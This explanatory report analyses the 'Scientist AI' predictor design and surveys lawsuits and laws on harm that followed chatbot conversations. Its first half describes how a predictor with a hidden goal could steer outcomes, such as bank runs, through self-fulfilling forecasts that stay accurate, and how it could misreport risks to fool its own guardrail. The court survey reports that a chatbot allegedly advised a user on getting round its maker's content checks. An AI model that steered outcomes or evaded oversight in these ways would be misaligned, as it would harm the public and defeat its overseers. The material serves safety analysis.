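The design requires this property of the training process, but not of every network produced during training, because a partly trained network makes lopsided errors. Bengio and colleagues prove that the Bayesian target has the property. A predictor that answers 0.5 to every question also has it, so the property doesn't imply accuracy.

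Their main example is a counter that starts at 0 and moves one step left or right at a time. The predictor announces the chance of a step to the right. The actual chance equals the announcement, except that it never falls below 1/4 or rises above 3/4, so any announcement in that range is correct.

An AI aiming to move the counter to +10 could announce 0.75 whenever the counter was to the left of 10 and 0.25 whenever it was to the right. The counter would reach 10 after 20 steps on average. Every forecast would be accurate, so no accuracy check could reveal that the AI was steering the counter.

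Consequence-invariance does rule it out. The relevant rearrangement is a mirror image that turns every future step to the right into a step to the left and every announcement p into 1 − p. If z is the counter's position, an invariant predictor must satisfy

Q(right | z) = 1 − Q(right | −z).

It must announce 0.5 at position 0, and if it announces 0.75 at −3, it must announce 0.25 at +3. The steering AI announces 0.75 at all three positions.

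But an AI that aimed to keep the counter at 0 would pass. It would announce 0.75 when the counter was left of zero and 0.25 when it was right of zero, a pattern that is its own mirror image. In the long run, the counter would be within one step of zero about 78% of the time. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the property doesn't protect against targets like this, which mirroring leaves unchanged. Invariance can prevent an AI from favoring one side, but the same equation would also let it drive the counter away from zero, as long as it pushed equally hard in both directions.

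The protection is stronger if the counter moves around a circle from a random starting point. No position is then special, so an invariant predictor can't steer toward any particular one.

A bank run has no such mirror image. Without a forecast, the chance of a run is 0.3 and the chance of no run is 0.7, so no permitted rearrangement swaps the two. The protection depends on how many symmetrical alternatives an outcome has and whether the predictor's language can express them. Bengio and colleagues call this a critical caveat but don't analyze it. They also say that outsiders would have difficulty verifying the property from a system's behavior. For the bank, then, the case against steering depends mostly on the rule that consequences must not affect training.

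### Code that picks the answer

The code around the predictor, which Bengio and colleagues call the *scaffold*, has to decide what to publish. It looks for a forecast q that satisfies

q = Q(run | do(answer = q)).

The self-consistent forecast for the original bank is 0.6. If there are several self-consistent forecasts, the scaffold must choose among them by explicit criteria that people can audit. One permitted criterion is the lowest predicted chance of harm.

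If no forecast is self-consistent, the scaffold can publish the forecast closest to its predicted result. The deposit insurer from the first section lowers the chance of a run from 0.7 to 0.1, but steps in only if the announced risk is 0.5 or higher. The gap between forecast and result is smallest, about 0.2, for an announcement just below 0.5. The scaffold would therefore publish a number slightly too low to bring in the insurer, and 70% of such banks would have runs.

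A scaffold that minimized predicted harm could announce 0.5 instead. That forecast would be off by 0.4, but only 10% of the banks would have runs. The predictor would be equally honest in both cases.

### Comparing an answer with silence

Before publishing, the scaffold applies a *guardrail*. The designers name a harmful event H, and the predictor estimates its chance if the system releases the answer and if it says nothing. The guardrail compares these chances as log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). It withholds the answer if

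log-odds of H after release − log-odds of H after silence

reaches a chosen threshold. A decrease counts as zero.

If H is a bank run, the log-odds are −0.85 after silence and 0.41 after a forecast of 0.6. Releasing the forecast raises the log-odds by about 1.25, which multiplies the odds of a run by 3.5. A guardrail would withhold the forecast if its threshold were 1 and release it if its threshold were 1.5.

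Measuring the change in log-odds makes the guardrail sensitive to rare disasters. An answer that raised a risk from 0.1% to 0.35% would also add about 1.25 to the log-odds, but would cause only 2.5 extra cases per thousand, compared with 300 for the bank. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would and a 30% chance that releasing the 55% figure would lead to harm, so the system declines to answer.

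The guardrail is a but-for test because it compares the chance of harm with and without the answer. For this bank, a threshold of 1.25 matches the civil standard of proof, because a forecast of 0.6 exactly doubles the risk. But the guardrail lacks the law's second step and doesn't account for readers' free choices. The increase is 1.25 whether the readers are informed depositors or automatic trading programs. The man who prepared the heroin syringe in *Kennedy* would probably have failed this test, although the House of Lords held that the user's free choice broke the causal link.

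The guardrail therefore partly makes up for objectives that don't take readers into account. For example, if it predicted that a particular user would take fasting advice to a dangerous extreme, it could withhold the advice from them.

The guardrail can also suppress a true warning. The comparison assumes that silence is the cautious option, and Bengio and colleagues say that situations where silence is itself risky need a separate analysis. Suppose designers name road deaths as the harm, and a storm forecast would make thousands of people flee by car. The guardrail could withhold the forecast because some of them would crash, even if many more would drown at home. Naming all storm deaths as the harm would fix this, but designers would have to think of it beforehand. In a bank run, a warning might save the first depositors in the queue and ruin the last, so even a broader definition would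 require a judgment about whose losses count.

Depositors may also treat a refusal as bad news if they learn that the system refuses when a forecast would be dangerous. Suppose a refusal raises the chance of a run to 0.5. Releasing a forecast of 0.6 would then add only 0.41 to the log-odds compared with refusing, so the guardrail with a threshold of 1 would allow it. The guardrail therefore blocks fewer forecasts as refusals become more alarming.

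Many private answers could each pass a risk check and still do harm together. If answers to ten thousand depositors jointly raised the chance of a run from 0.3 to 0.6, each would add an average of 0.000125 to the log-odds, far below any practical threshold. Bengio and colleagues recognize this problem and suggest a risk budget shared across answers. With a budget of 1 in log-odds, about 8,000 depositors would get an answer before the system stopped.

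### How likely is a dangerous predictor?

The guardrail relies on the predictor's own estimates, so it fails if the predictor underestimates harm. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor *dangerous* if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than a set limit, compared with never answering at all. The limit applies to all its answers together. Their main theorem bounds the probability that training produces such a predictor:

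P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

Suppose we sort randomly initialized networks into narrow bands by their training loss. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band, and C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share of a band. After training, the dangerous share of each band is therefore at most C_bad × R_shell. The probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is the average of these shares over all bands, so it can't be higher either. With invented values of one in a billion for R_shell and 1,000 for C_bad, the probability would be at most one in a million.

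The theorem is useful only if R_shell and C_bad are both small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R_shell is tiny for harms that require many coordinated errors. In their example, a predictor screens a mental-health chatbot's messages. To severely harm 100 healthy users, it might have to misjudge 100 dangerous messages per user. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They argue that C_bad should be small too, because training without feedback from consequences does not directly favor dangerous predictors.

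Bengio and colleagues assume independent errors only in their illustration, not in the theorem. But in real networks, one cause can produce thousands of errors. A predictor that had wrongly learned that users rarely act on a chatbot's suggestions might misjudge all 10,000 messages. To guard against this, the design requires training to include enough questions about harm that such a mistake would raise the loss. Even so, Bengio and colleagues accept that dangerous predictors could be much more common if training barely penalized the errors that matter.

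The argument for a small R_shell also applies poorly to a single public forecast, because one moderate underestimate of the depositors' reaction could be enough to release the forecast that starts a run. The argument applies better to the ten thousand private answers, since the predictor would have to underestimate the risk repeatedly.

Bengio and colleagues limit their claim to goals that arise inside the predictor, which excludes honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, agents that people build on top of the predictor, and groups of predictors that interact. The theorem also measures harm by the Bayesian target's estimates, so it doesn't establish that the data contain enough information to recognize a danger. It doesn't cover a developer who engineers the prior or the data to steer the result. Researchers can't calculate C_bad or R_shell directly. They could disprove a claim that R_shell is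 small by finding many dangerous predictors with similar losses, but finding none wouldn't prove it.

The paper reports no experiment on a trained predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions, and says the team proposes experiments to test them. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the main components at scale. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026) says LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. LawZero's *Research*, an incomplete list of the organization's papers, includes experiments on existing language models but no test of a trained Scientist AI predictor, and no such test has been found elsewhere.

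The closest evidence comes from the small models that Krueger's team studied. Those trained by ordinary gradient descent almost never exploited the hidden incentive until the researchers selected models by their results, which supports the rule against selecting for consequences. Models trained by Q-learning sometimes exploited it without that selection, but they were learning from outcomes that their own actions had changed, which can't happen during a single round of training on a fixed dataset.

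### Answering with a range

Heitzig would not let the scaffold choose the answer either. In his example, a founder asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will also read the answer. A forecast of 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 would prove accurate once announced, though 0.8 is unstable because a slightly different forecast would lead toward 0.1 or 0.9. The founder's question gives no reason to prefer any of the three. Heitzig argues that picking one is an act, and that a capable AI could learn to pick forecasts that lead to outcomes it favors.

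His oracle reports a set of probabilities instead. If the only requirement were that the chance after publication lies somewhere in the set, someone would still have to choose which set to report, because 0.1 alone and 0.9 alone would both qualify. The full range from 0 to 1 would always qualify, but it would give the founder no information.

Heitzig therefore uses a stronger condition, based on the idea that a reader may narrow the set down and act on part of it. Write f(C) for the chance of the event after the oracle reports the set C, and f(∅) for the chance if it gives no answer. The report must satisfy

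C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }.

The set contains every chance that would result from readers acting on some part of it, and no other values. These parts include the empty one, which stands for no answer. Enlarging a set never removes any of its parts, so the Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that a smallest such set exists.

We can build the set for the bank by starting with the no-answer forecast of 0.3 and adding each correction on the way to 0.6. If the answer must be an unbroken interval, it is 0.3 to 0.6.

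Heitzig proves that the interval runs from the no-answer forecast to the self-consistent forecast that repeated correction would reach. The proof assumes that a higher forecast never lowers the chance of the event and that this chance doesn't jump as the forecast changes. It also assumes that the reaction to a range always lies between the lowest and highest reactions to the individual values in it.

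The interval is somewhat useful to a bank examiner, because its ends show how much difference publishing the forecast could make, but it is less useful to a depositor. Whatever part of the range the depositors act on, the chance of a run ends up between 0.45 and 0.6. The lower half of the range is there only because the interval includes the case where no answer is given, so Heitzig's objection to no-answer forecasts applies to the low end of his interval. The bank also had only one self-consistent forecast, 0.6, so reporting it wouldn't have required choosing between forecasts.

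The range may not show whether a forecast does harm. Suppose the bank's insurer sends in cash when the forecast p is high, so that the chance of a run is 0.6 − 0.5p. With no answer, the chance is 0.6. Reporting 0.6 lowers it to 0.3, and reporting 0.3 makes it 0.45. If a range again provokes no reactions beyond those to its individual values, the smallest interval is 0.3 to 0.6. The oracle would therefore give the same answer for this bank, where the self-consistent forecast cuts the risk by a third, as for one where it doubles the risk.

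Heitzig assumes the founder has a 0.4 chance of success if she gets no answer. Because 0.4 is below the unstable value of 0.8, repeated forecasts drift down to 0.1, and the smallest set leaves out 0.8 and 0.9. Heitzig also offers a wider version that includes every self-consistent forecast. It gives the founder a range of 0.1 to 0.9, which treats all three forecasts alike but barely helps her decide whether to quit her job.

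A range may be more useful inside a guardrail. If the predictor gave a range for the chance of harm, the system could use the upper end to decide whether to release an answer, withhold it or defer the decision. Ambiguity would then make the system more cautious without anyone having to read the range.

### Who chooses the rule?

A rule fixed in advance removes the AI's discretion, but someone still has to choose the rule. At one of Perdomo's banks, any announced chance of a run becomes the true chance. Suppose the chance is 0.3 if nobody publishes a forecast.

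| Rule | Answer | Chance of a run afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the self-consistent forecast with the least predicted harm (Bengio and colleagues) | 0 | 0 |
| Choose the forecast that commits least about the future (Fornasiere and colleagues) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Report the smallest interval (Heitzig) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Report the smallest interval containing every self-consistent forecast (Heitzig) | 0 to 1 | Depends on how readers use the range |

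Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that an AI can choose without regard to consequences by committing as little as possible. For a yes-or-no event, this most naturally means forecasting 0.5, the most uncertain answer. For this bank, that rule raises the chance of a run from 0.3 to 0.5, while the consequence-based rule prevents runs altogether. A developer can audit all four rules. The three single-number answers are all perfectly accurate, so accuracy is no reason to prefer one of them.

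A designer who has seen this table knows what each rule will do, so the designer is choosing between outcomes even if the predictor isn't. Choosing the rule with the least predicted harm is an attempt to prevent runs, and most depositors would presumably welcome it. Whether choosing the rule that gives 0.5 is an attempt to cause runs depends on the designer's reasons.

A malicious designer would have an easier method. The operator who bet against the bank could name a recovery in its share price as the "harmful event". The guardrail would then block reassuring answers and release frightening ones, even though the predictor's forecasts were undistorted. With the Scientist AI, this purpose would appear in code that a person could read, whereas in an ordinary language model it might be spread across billions of numbers. This advantage disappears if only the operator can see the code.

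### Goals that nobody chose

LawZero says in its account of the design that a system "cares" about consequences if they influence its outputs in some way. By that definition, even a system that honestly forecasts 0.6 "cares", because its forecast would have been 0.3 if depositors didn't react. The definition of intention by Ward's team suits the question better, since under it an agent can intend a result only if the result affects its utility. A run on the bank doesn't affect the predictor's training loss, so a predictor that only minimizes that loss can foresee the run without aiming at it.

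But training might accidentally produce a network that has some other goal. Such a network could give a false estimate of how strongly depositors react, though it couldn't simply announce a probability of 1.0, because the scaffold chooses the announcement. Suppose it estimated the strength of their reaction at 0.65 when the true figure was 0.5. The scaffold would calculate and publish a self-consistent forecast of 0.86, and the chance of a run would be 0.73 instead of 0.6. Since the guardrail relies on the same network, the network could also falsely predict that publishing the forecast would make no difference.

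Records from many similar banks would expose this, because the forecasts would be 0.86 and only 73% of the banks would have runs. Records from Perdomo's banks wouldn't. If the network falsely gave 0.9 as the only self-consistent forecast, the scaffold would publish 0.9 and 90% of the banks would have runs, so the network's record would look perfect. Training would penalize the false answer only if the data showed how such banks react to *other* forecasts, and those data are the hardest for developers to get.

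Bengio and colleagues reply that harmful misreporting would have to be consistent across many questions, and that the training loss penalizes such errors. They also expect hidden goals to be easier to find because the system has to explain its estimates in words. But they acknowledge that a network may have beliefs that don't appear in its output.

Researchers could test part of this by training many predictors from different random starting points on simulated banks, leaving some announcements out of the data, and then asking the predictors about those announcements. If the predictors' errors would make the scaffold cause runs about as often as prevent them, that would fit the claim that training doesn't favor either outcome. A consistent lean toward runs would show that a system can steer depositors toward runs even if nothing in its training rewarded it for causing them, though it wouldn't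 prove that the networks had a goal.

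## What have courts and legislatures said about harm that follows AI advice?

Families in the United States have sued chatbot companies over suicides, killings and medical emergencies that followed conversations with an AI. These cases raise the same question as a public forecast of a bank run, which is whether a person's own choice breaks the causal link between an AI's words and the harm. They differ from such a forecast in that most involve a chatbot that talked with one person for weeks or months.

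As of early December 2026, no US court appears to have decided whether a chatbot caused the harm alleged in a lawsuit. The main rulings decided only whether lawsuits could continue. At that stage, a judge assumes that the facts a family alleges are true, without deciding whether they are.

### How courts treated suicide before chatbots

American courts traditionally treated suicide as an intervening act that ended the legal responsibility of anyone who had harmed the person earlier. In *Scheffer v. Railroad Company* (1881), a man injured in a train collision became mentally ill and killed himself eight months later. The US Supreme Court held that his own act, not the railroad's carelessness, was the legal cause of his death.

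Later courts made exceptions, some of which resemble Hart and Honoré's. A court can still find a causal link if the defendant's conduct left the person too disturbed to understand or control what they were doing. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeal court went further for intentional wrongs. It held that someone who means to cause serious mental distress can be liable if the distress is a substantial factor in a suicide, even if the victim was sane and could have resisted the impulse. If the defendant had only been careless, the same facts might not establish a causal link.

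Hospitals and jails can also be liable, because they control the people in their custody and have a duty to keep them safe. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the California Supreme Court refused to place a similar duty on pastors who had counseled a young man before his suicide. Like the pastors, a chatbot can talk to someone but can't detain them, though unlike the pastors' counseling, it is a product sold to millions of people.

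A few courts have held people responsible for words alone. Michelle Carter, a 17-year-old in Massachusetts, urged her boyfriend by text and phone to kill himself. When he abandoned the attempt, she told him to continue, and he died. A judge convicted her of involuntary manslaughter in 2017, and the state's highest court upheld the conviction in 2019. The court accepted that her pressure had overcome his will.

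English law has also moved away from the old rule. Four months after *Kennedy*, the House of Lords decided *Corr v IBC Vehicles* (2008). A machine had badly injured a factory worker, who became severely depressed and killed himself almost six years later. The Lords held his employer liable because he had been too ill to make a free and informed decision.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III died by suicide in February 2024, at age 14, after months of talking to chatbots on Character.AI, an app whose characters imitate fictional people, celebrities and therapists. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. Tech Justice Law, a group that represents her, describes his suicide as the predictable result of months of manipulation by the app's characters.

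Garcia mainly alleges emotional dependence and encouragement. Sewell believed he was in love with a character, who asked him to stay faithful to her. In their last exchange, he asked what would happen if he came home to her right away, and she urged him to. Neither message mentioned death, so a jury might have had to decide both how he understood her reply and how it affected him.

Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the case continue in her *Order* (2025). The companies had argued that they owed Sewell no legal duty. Under older Florida cases, nobody is liable for another person's suicide without such a duty, though taking custody of someone can create one. Garcia conceded that the companies never had physical custody of her son but argued that their control over the app was enough. Conway found that Garcia had cited no legal authority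 for this.

Conway accepted a different basis for the duty. Florida's Supreme Court held in 1992 that anyone whose activity creates a general, foreseeable risk to others must take care to reduce it. Garcia had alleged that the companies knew about the app's dangers before they released it and could control them. If that was true, they owed a duty. This reasoning is closer to the foreseeability rule than to Hart and Honoré's, because it depends on the risk the companies created and not on how free Sewell was. Conway never discussed whether Sewell's own act was an intervening one.

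Conway did touch on causation elsewhere. Garcia's product claims covered design choices, such as giving characters human mannerisms and not checking users' ages. Conway wrote that the harmful conversations were "only possible because of the alleged design defects". That is a but-for claim about whether the design led to the conversations, not whether the conversations led to Sewell's death.

Legal cause came up directly only in the claim that the companies failed to warn people. In Florida, a missing warning isn't the legal cause of an injury if the person wouldn't have read it or already knew the danger. Garcia alleged that if she had known the risks, she would have kept Sewell off the app and looked for other help. Conway thought this was enough. The choice that mattered for this claim was therefore the mother's, and the missing warning allegedly deprived her of it.

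Garcia also claimed that the app was deceptive because its characters insisted they were real people. She alleged that Sewell was too immature to understand that the character he loved wasn't real, and Conway let this claim continue too. That allegation would have mattered under Hart and Honoré's rule, which makes exceptions for children and deception.

In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Goldman calls the distinction between the app's design and its content illusory, because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. His objection has some force for causation, since the app's human mannerisms could have affected Sewell only through the words on his screen. Age checks, however, might have kept him away from every conversation.

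Goldman expected the parties to argue many of these points again at summary judgment, when a judge considers the evidence. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before the case reached that stage. The court then dismissed the case, giving them 90 days to finalize the agreement or ask to reopen it for good cause.

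### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in California in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT informed, instructed and encouraged him. The *First Amended Complaint*, written by their lawyers at Edelson PC, alleges that ChatGPT "wasn't just providing information" but was building a relationship that drew him away from his family. It also alleges that ChatGPT discussed methods with him, validated his plans, urged him to keep them from his family and offered to draft a note.

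The family attributes these answers to decisions at OpenAI. OpenAI originally instructed ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm. According to the complaint, OpenAI replaced that instruction in May 2024 with instructions to let users feel heard and never quit the conversation, although it also told ChatGPT not to encourage self-harm. OpenAI allegedly loosened the rules again in February 2025. The family says Adam then went from a few dozen chats a day to more than 300, and his messages about self-harm increased tenfold.

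The timing fits the family's account but doesn't prove it. A teenager in worsening distress might have talked to ChatGPT more under either set of rules, just as weak banks in the earlier example were already more likely to have runs. Their case would be stronger if they could show that the old rules would have produced different answers to the same messages, and that those answers would have made a difference to him.

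In the answer it filed in November 2025, OpenAI wrote that the full chat history shows that Adam's death "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told ChatGPT he had had significant risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he used it.

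OpenAI also pleaded misuse. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations* quotes the company's list of possible causes, which includes unauthorized, unintended and unforeseeable use of ChatGPT. But OpenAI also questioned the extent to which "any 'cause' can be attributed to" the death. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, told Insurance Journal (2025) that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

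Adam's prior risk factors are relevant to whether he would have died without ChatGPT, but they can't settle the question. The bank was also at risk before the announcement, and the announcement still doubled that risk. Adam's history could also support his parents' case, because they allege that he told ChatGPT about his distress and that OpenAI's systems tracked his decline. The more the company knew about his condition, the harder it is to call his death unforeseeable.

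The 100 referrals are good evidence that ChatGPT sometimes did what a careful adviser would do, but they don't show what effect its other answers had. If it recommended help in one message and validated his plans in the next, a jury would have to consider the combined effect of both. The misuse defense depends on what OpenAI should have expected. A rule against discussing self-harm may show that the company didn't want users to discuss it, but also that it expected some would.

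### One set of conversations and two deaths

In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Connecticut. Both estates sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. Adams's heirs, whose case is in a California state court, allege that the chatbot intensified Soelberg's "paranoid delusions" and helped direct them at her (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025).

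Soelberg's estate sued in federal court. Its administrator, Emily Lyons, alleges that ChatGPT told Soelberg he wasn't crazy and convinced him that his mother was trying to kill him. She also makes a but-for claim, quoted in Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*, that the deaths wouldn't have happened without Soelberg's "relationship" with the chatbot. Both estates therefore describe encouragement, but in one case the choice that matters most is Soelberg's choice to kill someone else, and in the other it is his choice to kill himself. Daily Journal (2026) makes the same distinction.

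OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss the case before it or pause it until the state court had finished. *OpenAI Says State Action Should Take Lead In ChatGPT Murder-Suicide Case* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that the company argued the two cases would duplicate each other. Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026. He wrote that whether ChatGPT encouraged delusions in a way that caused Adams's death is "not necessarily coextensive" with whether it did so in a way that caused Soelberg's suicide. He added that OpenAI may have known about one risk and not the other. He didn't decide whether ChatGPT caused either death.

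The distinction seems right, because Adams made no choice that could break the causal link. In her case, the possible intervening act is her son's crime. If Lyons's account is true, her son was mistaken about the most important fact, since he thought she was trying to kill him. Under Hart and Honoré's rule, a choice based on that mistake might leave the link intact. But he seems to have brought some of his delusions to ChatGPT, so a court would have to work out how much the chatbot added.

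His suicide raises a further difficulty. Killing his mother may have been a reason for it, so the causal chain from the chatbot to his death could run through two of his own acts.

### Shootings and the duty to warn

Two other groups of lawsuits concern users who shot people. The victims never consulted the chatbot, and the user's decision to commit a crime came between its answers and their injuries.

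Tiru Chabba died in a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. His widow, Vandana Joshi, sued OpenAI and the man charged with the shooting, Phoenix Ikner, in May 2026. According to Claims Journal (2026), the family calls ChatGPT a co-conspirator because Ikner allegedly used information from it to plan and carry out the attack. The family mainly alleges that the chatbot informed him, but also says that it encouraged the shooting.

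OpenAI denies that ChatGPT encouraged harm, saying it gave factual answers available from public sources (Martin, 2026, *The widow of a man killed in a Florida mass shooting*). In September 2026 the company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it couldn't have known what the shooter was planning and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). Joshi replied in October that the constitutional right to free speech doesn't protect OpenAI's conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). The court appears not to have ruled on the motion by early December.

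These arguments challenge different parts of the causal claim. If Ikner could easily have found the same information elsewhere, the attack might have happened without ChatGPT, so ChatGPT's answers might not be a but-for cause. If OpenAI couldn't have foreseen the attack, the answers might not be a legal cause. But under the foreseeability rule, the family could still win by showing that the conversations gave OpenAI good reason to guard against this kind of violence.

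On February 10, 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and injured dozens more in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before taking her own life. Victims and their relatives accuse OpenAI of negligence and of aiding and abetting her. The province has also sued, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026).

The case against OpenAI is partly about its failure to warn the police. The company had flagged and banned Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025 after she described gun violence, and its employees discussed a warning but decided against it. IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), a Chinese news report, attributes these details to *The Wall Street Journal* and cites a *Mother Jones* report that ChatGPT had advised her on how to get around OpenAI's content checks.

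OpenAI asked a federal court in California to dismiss these lawsuits, and a less redacted version of its motion became public on December 7, 2026. It argues that it doesn't have the special duty of a psychotherapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person. California's Supreme Court created that duty in *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976), after a patient told his therapist that he meant to kill a young woman and later killed her. The comparison helps OpenAI if Van Rootselaar never named a target, but less so if the plaintiffs can show that OpenAI's staff recognized a serious threat.

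Even if there was a duty to warn, the plaintiffs would have to show that a warning would have made a difference. Eight months before the attack, the police would have had to take it seriously and find a lawful way to stop her. The causal chain would therefore include a hypothetical decision by the police as well as the attacker's own.

OpenAI also says that ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. These figures are evidence of caution, but the answers ChatGPT did give matter more for causation. According to the company, she complained about the new version after repeated safety responses and said she would use other AI tools, and her use of ChatGPT then fell by over 90%. If she could get what she wanted elsewhere, that would weaken the claim that the attack depended on ChatGPT.

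Judge Jacqueline Corley had ruled a few days earlier that most of the conversations could become public. That would let people check both sides' accounts against the chats, but she did not rule on whether the chats caused the shooting.

Florida's Attorney General made similar claims on behalf of the public in a June 2026 complaint, which alleges that OpenAI's misrepresentations and carelessness led to mass shooters being "aided and abetted" and vulnerable people being "encouraged into suicide". The state is suing to make OpenAI comply with Florida's consumer protection law. Because the case is about business practices, the state may not need to prove what caused each death.

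A California judge has intervened before a threatened harm occurred. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports on a woman who said ChatGPT had fueled her former boyfriend's delusions about her and helped him harass her. In April, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account blocked until a further hearing in May. A judge can grant a temporary order like this based on a risk of future harm, without deciding who would be responsible for it.

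### Medical advice and the other California cases

Medical cases may be easier for plaintiffs, because the user was trying to get better. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes an October 2026 lawsuit by the parents of a woman with epilepsy, who allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that was keeping her alive. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a pastor's allegation that inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to delay treatment until he had a massive blood clot in his lungs.

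The allegation in the epilepsy case is closest to instruction. If it is true, the woman chose to follow the schedule without knowing what it would do to her, so even Hart and Honoré's rule probably wouldn't treat her choice as breaking the causal link. OpenAI could still dispute what ChatGPT told her or argue that she should have asked a doctor. Suicide cases are harder for plaintiffs under that rule because the person may have understood and wanted the result.

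California's state courts now have many of these lawsuits. Seven suits filed there in 2025 accused OpenAI of causing or contributing to suicides. OpenAI's March 2026 motion in the Soelberg case referred to a recently consolidated state action. More cases have followed, including three that Tech Justice Law (2026) filed in San Francisco in October, one over the death of a 15-year-old. None of these courts appears to have ruled on intervening acts, and the court in the Raine case hasn't ruled on causation either.

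The cases differ both in what the chatbot allegedly did and in whose choice came next.

| Case | What the chatbot allegedly did | Choice between its words and the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia | Encouraged | A child's choice to end his own life |
| Raine | Informed, instructed and encouraged | A child's choice to end his own life |
| Adams's estate | Encouraged | A user's choice to kill his mother |
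| Soelberg's estate | Encouraged | The same user's choice to end his own life |
| Florida State University | Informed and encouraged | A user's choice to kill other people |
| Tumbler Ridge | Assisted, while OpenAI failed to warn the police | A user's choice to kill other people |
| Epilepsy medication | Instructed | A patient's choice to follow medical advice |

The parties in these cases disagree about whether the companies could have predicted the deaths, but nobody alleges that a chatbot helped cause a death by predicting it. Garcia and the Raines call the deaths predictable, and OpenAI says it couldn't have known what the Florida shooter would do. A court that reached the question of causation might therefore have to decide whether a company knew what was in messages that no employee had read.

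### What new laws change about causation

California's AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If an AI adviser announces a forecast of 0.6 and a bank run follows, the adviser's maker can't escape liability by arguing that the AI chose the number on its own.

The maker can still blame the depositors, because AB 316 expressly lets defendants present other evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. The law therefore prevents the AI from counting as the free agent who breaks the causal link, but it doesn't change the rule for human beings. OpenAI's main defenses in the Raine case, prior risk factors and misuse, don't depend on the argument that the law prohibits.

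The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) treats software, including AI, as a product, so manufacturers are liable for its defects even if they weren't careless. The directive covers products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. An injured person must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the directive makes this easier in some cases.

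Courts must presume the causal link if the claimant has proved a defect and the damage is of a kind that typically results from it. They must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but technical or scientific complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove. Manufacturers can rebut these presumptions. In a case like Raine, the second presumption could help a family connect a flaw in the model to its answers. It might help less in connecting those answers to the user's decision, because that link is hard to prove for psychological as well as technical reasons.

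The directive also doesn't reduce a manufacturer's liability to the victim when a defect and another person's act together cause the damage, but a court may reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person's own fault contributed. The victims of a shooting would be in a stronger position than a user who knowingly misused a chatbot. Both would first have to show that the defect was a cause of the damage. The directive doesn't define causation, so national courts could still disagree about when a later crime means the defect no longer counts as a cause.

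It is also unclear how far the directive covers bad advice. According to its introductory text, information isn't a product. In 2021, under the previous directive, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case about an Austrian newspaper that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader followed the tip and had a toxic reaction. The court held that the inaccurate advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot company could rely on this reasoning, but an injured user could reply that the software that generated the advice is itself a product. The depositors in the bank example couldn't use the directive to recover lost savings, because it doesn't cover purely financial losses.

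The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims based on fault. Under certain conditions, courts would have presumed that the defendant's fault caused the AI's output. But the claimant would still have had to prove that the output caused the damage, which can depend on whether a reader chose to act on the output.

The proposal's introductory text went further and said there was no need to cover harm from a human decision when the AI had only provided information or advice. The Commission reasoned that causation is no harder to prove in such cases than when no AI is involved. That is plausible when a doctor reads one recommendation and writes down her reasons, but less convincing when someone has exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot or when ten thousand depositors have each received a different answer. The Commission announced in February 2025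 that it would withdraw the proposal, citing a lack of agreement.

The US SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft in early December 2026, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). That description fits an AI agent that breaks into someone's computer. It fits an AI adviser less well, because the adviser only answers a question and the user does the harm. Whether such an answer would count as an action against the victim could depend on the wording of any final law.

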